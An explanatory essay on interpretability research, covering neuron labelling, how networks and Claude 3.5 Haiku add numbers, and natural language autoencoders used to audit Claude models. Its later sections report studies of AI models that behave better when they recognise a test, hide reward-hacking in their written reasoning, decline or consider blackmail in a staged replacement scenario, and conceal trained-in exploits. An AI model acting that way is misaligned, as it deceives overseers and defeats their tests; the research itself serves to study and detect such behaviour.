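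Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They used these connections to group the neuron's strong activations into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

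- A second model used a description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model guessed the neuron's strength word by word. When these guesses replaced the real activations, they undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what could be restored.
- The descriptions enabled agents to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

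This is much better evidence than a person's impression that a description fits, because each test compares the description with the neuron's activity. But the 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of both active and inactive passages, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each active passage it correctly identifies. The 73 per cent applies only to strong activations.

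Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for questions about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

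*DUNE* (2026) gives examples of neurons that do appear to respond to unrelated things, from Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model. One neuron responded to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The evidence is the texts that activated each neuron, and Shone and Dunlap's example shows that such texts can look unrelated even when the neuron's outputs are related. The examples also illustrate a method for splitting neurons and aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

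### The critics

According to MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the essay further than he intended, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

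Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now, because all three made these comments before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, so tests by others matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

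One such test came from a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had measured in only one model how many neurons it needs at a time. The group applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 open models, and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary models, which don't use experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number of neurons rose all the same:

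| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The comparison may be slightly unfair to large models. They usually start with a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9 per cent is a stricter limit for them, but this could hardly explain a twentyfold increase.

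The group also found that Goodfire's model was less sparse than it had looked, because Tigges and colleagues had not counted one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, although 12 per cent would have been enough if all of them had been ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. If a router sends an expert only recipes, every neuron in it will seem to specialise in cooking. The group hasn't yet checked this for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

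None of this contradicts the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main function. The group counted neurons without labelling them, and it plans to test that claim in a separate study.

### Naming the parts and following them

Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be right, because Cammarata asks whether people can say what each neuron does, while Hilton asks how much they understand of a whole model. A list of labelled neurons may explain very little about how the whole model works.

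Lipton's definitions make the same distinction: a model can be decomposable without being simulatable, like the spam filter with 50,000 words. If Cammarata is right, large language models are closer to being decomposable than most researchers thought, though a full account would also have to explain the weights between neurons. They are no closer to being simulatable. Reading the labels of 286,000 neurons at one second each would take 79 hours for a single token. If the estimate for Qwen3-32B also applied to Gemma 3, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 of those neurons would have no label.

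A person doesn't need to read every part of a model if a few parts account for most of its behaviour on the question at hand. Caruana and colleagues took this approach with their 4,456-term model, showing only the terms that mattered most for one patient. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports groups of seven to nine neurons tied to narrow behaviours, such as adding a plural "s" or choosing between "there is" and "there are". Researchers have also had some success with circuits for arithmetic. A person can follow nine neurons, but it is less clear that anything as broad as giving medical advice will depend on so few.

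A short list of neurons can also be one of several. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) selected groups of 12 neurons that could change a small model's answer to a question, then looked for the smallest subsets that were enough to change it. In Gemma-3-1B, 7 of the 8 questions where the full group worked had two such subsets with no neuron in common, compared with 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B. The paper calls the result exploratory, and it identified these separate subsets from the model's scores without checking the text the model would write. Still, someone who saw only one subset could easily mistake it for the only explanation.

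AI agents can read far more labels than people can, and Goodfire already uses agents to write descriptions. A person would then read the agent's summary, which may sound plausible but misdescribe how the model works. Someone would still have to test the summary by changing the neurons it cites.

Even a partial reading is useful for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so a company that only wants to block such text should probably train a classifier. Neurons were more useful to an auditor looking for behaviour that somebody had hidden in a model through further training. The auditor could compare each neuron before and after that training and concentrate on those that had changed,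 without understanding the rest of the model.

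## How networks add numbers, and how a language model says it does

Addition is a good task for studying how a network's neurons jointly compute an answer, because people know exactly how they add. At school they learn to add the last digits, carry a 1 if the result is 10 or more, and move one column to the left. Researchers can also test a network on every sum in a given range, but they can't test one on every possible photograph or patient record.

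### A clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. This is like telling the time on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. To add 100 and 50, a person would get 150, then subtract 113 for the full turn, leaving 37.

The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a single layer. In a transformer, attention components move information between tokens, and neurons process it at each token. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the unseen pairs right too, so it must have learned a general procedure.

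Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure from the weights. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and there is no need to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them as in school trigonometry:

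cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer.

With k = 14, one of the values the network used, each step of 1 turns the clock hand by 14 × 360/113 = 44.6 degrees. For 100 + 50, leaving out full turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. The cosine of the sum of these angles is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.86, and the sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.50. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, the position of 37.

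One angle is not enough, because 45 is only 3.2 degrees away from 37 on this clock and scores almost as high. The network therefore uses five values of k and adds up the scores:

| k | Score of 37 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The table counts all five equally, while the real network gives some of them more weight than others.

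### Testing whether the network uses the clock

The first clue was that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with a single value of k explained more than 85 per cent of the variation.

Waves alone are weak evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed this with language models of different designs trained on the same text. An LSTM, an older design, represented numbers with a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer did. But a simple classifier could identify the numbers' last digits from the transformer's representations, while it did no better than chance with the LSTM's. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the text shows such waves. Fu and colleagues name Nanda's paper among those that inferred too much from them.

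This criticism is fair to the first clue but not to the whole paper, because Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the network. When they removed any one of the five values of k from its output, its loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, its loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been increasing the loss. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values the formula predicts. The loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change.

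Knowing the procedure also let the researchers follow how the network learned it. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network would do if it could use only the five values of k. The clock procedure had developed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

### An unfamiliar procedure that people can follow

People don't add whole numbers with cosines, but anyone with a calculator and some knowledge of trigonometry can follow the clock method and predict the network's answers. This counts against the strong form of Fazi's claim, that people and machines share no concepts.

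Networks also learned to multiply modulo a prime number. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they do this by turning multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does, and an analysis suited to multiplication shows that only a few waves matter. The procedure had seemed harder to interpret than the one for addition because researchers used an analysis suited to addition, which made the networks appear to use nearly every possible wave.

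In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 3² = 9 counts as 2, and 3³ = 27 counts as 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and work out 3⁵ = 243, which counts as 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 also counts as 5.

In both cases, the researchers could explain the network because they already knew the mathematics it had learned to use. The work on addition also took a lot of manual effort, even though the network had only one layer. An explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same task. One alternative, called the Pizza, averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles.

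### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their examples was 36 + 59.

A person using the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. The model mainly did two things in parallel:

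- It estimated the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- It worked out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together these give 95, because the other numbers that end in 5, such as 85 and 105, are too far from 92. The researchers found no separate step for carrying. The procedure doesn't need one because the estimate is already in the nineties.

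This description is simplified. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also describes a path of medium precision between the two.

Like people, the model has memorised sums of single digits. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why it needs features for such specific pairs. Suppose a single unit could detect every pair that adds up to 5. Its total input would have to reach some threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so their two totals have the same sum. At least one of them must therefore reach the threshold too, and the unit will be active for a wrong pair. To avoid this, the model needs an intermediate step with features for particular pairs.

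The same feature was active in texts that contain no sums. In a list of scientific references, for example, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Their description of the feature, based on sums, therefore also predicted what the model would do in a very different context.

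### How to draw an attribution graph

These findings came from a tool called an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model arrived at one particular word or number. Researchers produce it as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what each layer of neurons does to the activations instead of rebuilding them. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token.
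2. They put these features in place of the neurons, which gives a more readable replacement model. For the prompt they are studying, they copy the attention patterns from the original and add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong, so that both models give exactly the same output.
3. They calculate the links. The strength of a link is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight between the two features, and the links into a feature add up to its total input.
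4. They discard the weak links, label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. They test the resulting diagram on the original model by changing its activations.

The last step is essential because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the effect of the features for "ends in 6" in Haiku. The features for the last digit of the sum became much weaker, while the estimate near 92 hardly changed. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they did the same to "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. They warn against reading too much into such exact numbers. The test is stronger evidence for separate paths than for any detailed account of how they combine.

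### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. Without corrections, the largest one for a small test model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the cases where the original was right but not very confident. The corrections hide this gap but don't explain it, because nobody can interpret them. Discarding weak links typically makes a graph ten times smaller, but it also reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20 per cent.

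The graphs also leave out how the model directs its attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analyzing even a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

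Addition was also unusually easy to study. The researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly what it responded to. Earlier, they had labelled features from examples of text and made numerous mistakes. For instance, they had labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can draw such a plot for a feature related to medical advice or refusing a request, so similar mistakes there would be harder to find.

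### Clocks and rules of thumb in larger models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something like Nanda's clock in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. The researchers describe each number with nine values: its size, and its cosine and sine on four clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours.

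On the clock with ten hours, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. This clock therefore gives the last digit of the sum, as one of the paths in Haiku does.

To test the description, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then restored the right one inside the network. Restoring the real activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Restoring only what the nine values describe raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. So the nine values capture most of what the model uses. But they couldn't find the exact step at which the model combines the two numbers. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network.

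Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a definite algorithm. Each neuron applies a rule of thumb, such as "the answer is between 90 and 100". Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku, but also found links that combine simple rules into more precise ones. They regard the clocks as broadly compatible with this, since a ten-hour clock and a rule about last digits do the same job. Some of the features they found, such as one for sums that start with 9, don't fit any clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that the clock may be one method among several, and it had less influence on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. The evidence so far fits a mixture of partial methods better than a single algorithm.

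Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, even though it represents the months as points on one. When the researchers copied part of the activations for this question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

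In one layer, 28 neurons carry out much of the addition, whether the model is adding months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Without them, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. With only these 28 neurons active in that layer, accuracy was still 86 per cent. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching them off made the model more likely to give a neighbouring number.

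The procedure also helps to explain some of the model's mistakes. In 63 per cent of the cases where it gave the wrong month, it had computed the right sum (30, for twenty months after October) but failed to convert it into the right month. How the conversion works is still unknown, and other models may use a different procedure.

### Carrying the 1

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain briefly how it got that. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. Their graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so the wording of the question had not made the model switch to the school method.

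Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of the school method in its training text. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation.

The model's account is plausible and correctly shows that 36 + 59 = 95, which is all a pupil needs to check the answer. It is partly right about how the model got the answer, because the memorised sum of 6 and 9 did play a role. But it leaves out the estimate of the answer's size and adds a carried 1, for which the researchers found no evidence. Their graph is incomplete, so they can't rule out that the model carried a 1.

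People also misreport how they reach their decisions, as the shoppers with the nylon stockings did, but someone who adds on paper can at least point to the 1 they carried. Even the model's mistakes might not show how it adds. It would answer 85 if it failed to carry the 1, but it might also answer 85 if its estimate was too low.

Something closer to carrying does happen in longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. A person starts on the right and knows each carry before using it. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. Wen and colleagues found that its activations reflect a quantity they call the carry potential:

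Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the first digit of the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

A person's carry is always a whole number, while the model seems to work with an imprecise estimate of Φ. If the true value is 1.98 and the estimate is 2.01, the model carries 2 instead of 1 and writes a digit that is one too high. This would explain why language models so often get a digit wrong by exactly one in long sums. Someone who took "carried the 1" literally would have no reason to expect more mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number.

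The exchange about 36 + 59 is a single example from a model that Anthropic has since replaced, so it doesn't show how often language models misdescribe their arithmetic. Haiku also wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the result.

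## A language model that suspected a test without saying so

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, unlike Haiku, which explained its sum only afterwards. This chain of thought is the explanation most people read. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model's written reasoning seldom mentioned that a situation might be a test. But a new tool that turns activations into English showed signs that the model had recognised some of the tests.

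A test can become worthless if the model recognises it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, unexpectedly had a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. The rate rose to about 8 per cent when researchers subtracted a direction associated with being in a test from the model's activations.

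People behave similarly. A shop assistant who suspects that a customer is an inspector will be more polite than usual. The inspector can ask about it afterwards, but has to rely on the assistant's answer. With a model, researchers can also examine the activations. Here, a model "suspects" a test only in the sense that its activations contain information indicating that it is being tested.

### What models leave out of their written reasoning

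A model computes its answer partly from its written reasoning, but that reasoning can omit other things that affect the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

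They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn full reward for wrong answers by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

These experiments made omissions easy, because a model can follow a hint without any intermediate steps. But when a calculation is too long to do all at once, the model has to write down intermediate results in order to use them, and a reader can follow along. This is a good argument for reading the reasoning, but it gets weaker as models do more without writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra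 less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From an activation to text and back

The tool Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 is called a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it in May. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text instead of a list of feature strengths. It works with three copies of the same language model:

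1. The target model reads some text. Its weights stay fixed, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an activation, AR(z).

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to minimise

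L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

where the average E runs over many activations and over the descriptions the verbalizer writes for each. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose a model had only two activations, equally common: (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about baking. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28) for dogs and (0.28, 0.96) for baking, each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, and the score is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

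The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by reducing its error. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that led to better reconstructions.

The formula doesn't require readable text, and in early runs some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the score rose. The researchers therefore trained first on summaries, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 and used a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to its original style.

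The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, answers based on the descriptions for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent accurate.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

If a description captures something the model uses, it should be possible to change what the model does by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times.

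The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two activations. Then they altered the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. Instead of "a starving rabbit", the line could now end in "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

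Adding a "mouse" direction might just make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The result is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the original behaviour with the public version of the model.

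The two edits support the main theme of each description but not its details. The text about the rabbit also included a quoted line about "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

### Looking for unspoken suspicion

In one of its tests, Anthropic checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. The model is placed in a simulated company, where it reads that Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be staged. But the verbalizer's text for one of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

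To measure this more widely, the researchers decoded 50 random tokens from each response. Another model then flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it flagged 16 per cent of responses in a test of destructive coding, although the model being tested never mentioned a test there. It flagged 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai. The share exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the tested model's own text never mentioned a test.

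These percentages depend heavily on the rule, which flags a response if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test. If such references were spread evenly, about one in every 290 descriptions would produce the 16 per cent figure. Similarly, one false alarm per 1,000 descriptions would flag about 5 per cent of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and use the percentages only to compare one situation with another.

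Since nobody can observe what the model suspected, the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when it should. It was higher on most tests than in real use. On all six evaluations they tried, it rose when they added a direction for being in a test to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

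The weak point is that the verbalizer is also a copy of Claude and can recognise a test as well as the target can. If the activation contains only the information that an AI has learned of an affair shortly before it is due to be replaced, the verbalizer could work out on its own that this sounds staged. Comparing tests with real use, or with more realistic prompts, can't rule this out, because realistic text also gives the verbalizer fewer clues. Subtracting the direction is better evidence, because the signs of suspicion decrease while the scenario stays the same.

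Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could add inferences of its own. They speculate that it has less room to do this than a model reading the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation. They also prefer it to asking the model whether it was being tested, since the model might not answer honestly.

The method also misses suspicion that is plain in the model's own text. In the blackmail test, that text mentioned a test more often than the decoded descriptions did. The descriptions did not mention a test even for tokens right next to such a remark.

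### False details and good scores

Much of what a verbalizer writes is false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for this verbalizer, in which 64 per cent of its claims about a text's themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details.

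Anthropic also released autoencoders for four open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them in two ways. In the first, a language model saw only the autoencoder's description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. In the second, another language model compared each claim in the description with the text.

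| Target model | Right continuation picked | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be enough to identify the right text even when most of its claims are wrong. In one example, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly stated that the passage was about somebody's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

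This can happen because of the training formula. In the example with dogs and baking, suppose the verbalizer described every text about dogs as about castles and every text about baking as about ships. The reconstructor could learn to turn "castle" into (1, 0) and "ship" into (0, 1). The score would be a perfect 1 even though every description was false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

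Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only a little, which makes a code based on the choice or order of words unlikely. But these changes preserve the meaning of the descriptions, so the test would not expose a consistent falsehood.

Zhang and Turner produced something close to this. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's usual summaries, and the other started from summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false.

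| | Started from usual summaries | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Final variance explained | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims at the start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders scored almost the same, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training also made the normal autoencoder less accurate. In another run, researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and training removed the sentence within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false statement can help if it varies with the activation.

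Part of the explanation may be that most of the score comes from a few true words. Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which discusses that last word, still reached 0.67.

Zhang and Turner used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's training texts. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more plausible claims, even though its score was lower, at 0.61. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but also further evidence that the score is a poor guide to whether claims are true.

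Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They advise people to read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirm any finding by other means. For Claude models, they found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. But in Lek and colleagues' training runs on three open models, false claims and badly written text increased as the score rose.

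A different training target may help. Lek and colleagues show that a true statement can earn no reward under the current target. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four directions is zero, so without a description no guess is better than any other. "It is horizontal" rules out two directions, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the best possible score doesn't change. Their alternative adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove it. "Horizontal" is then useful, because the noisy activation gives some idea of whether the direction is left or right. On three models, this kept most of the gain in information and limited the growth in false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also rejects reconstruction as the test, and judges each claim in a description separately.

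An auditor most wants to find claims that the text does not contain, such as that the model suspects a test. A judge that checks claims against the text alone would count these as unsupported even if they were true.

### Cases with a known answer

The best evidence that the descriptions can reveal unstated information comes from cases where researchers could check the truth independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's text referred to the language long before the model switched to it. In one case, it did so before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

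In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Attribution graphs, the method that had shown how Haiku adds, confirmed this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that it did so. AI agents that could use the autoencoder discovered this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without seeing the training data. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

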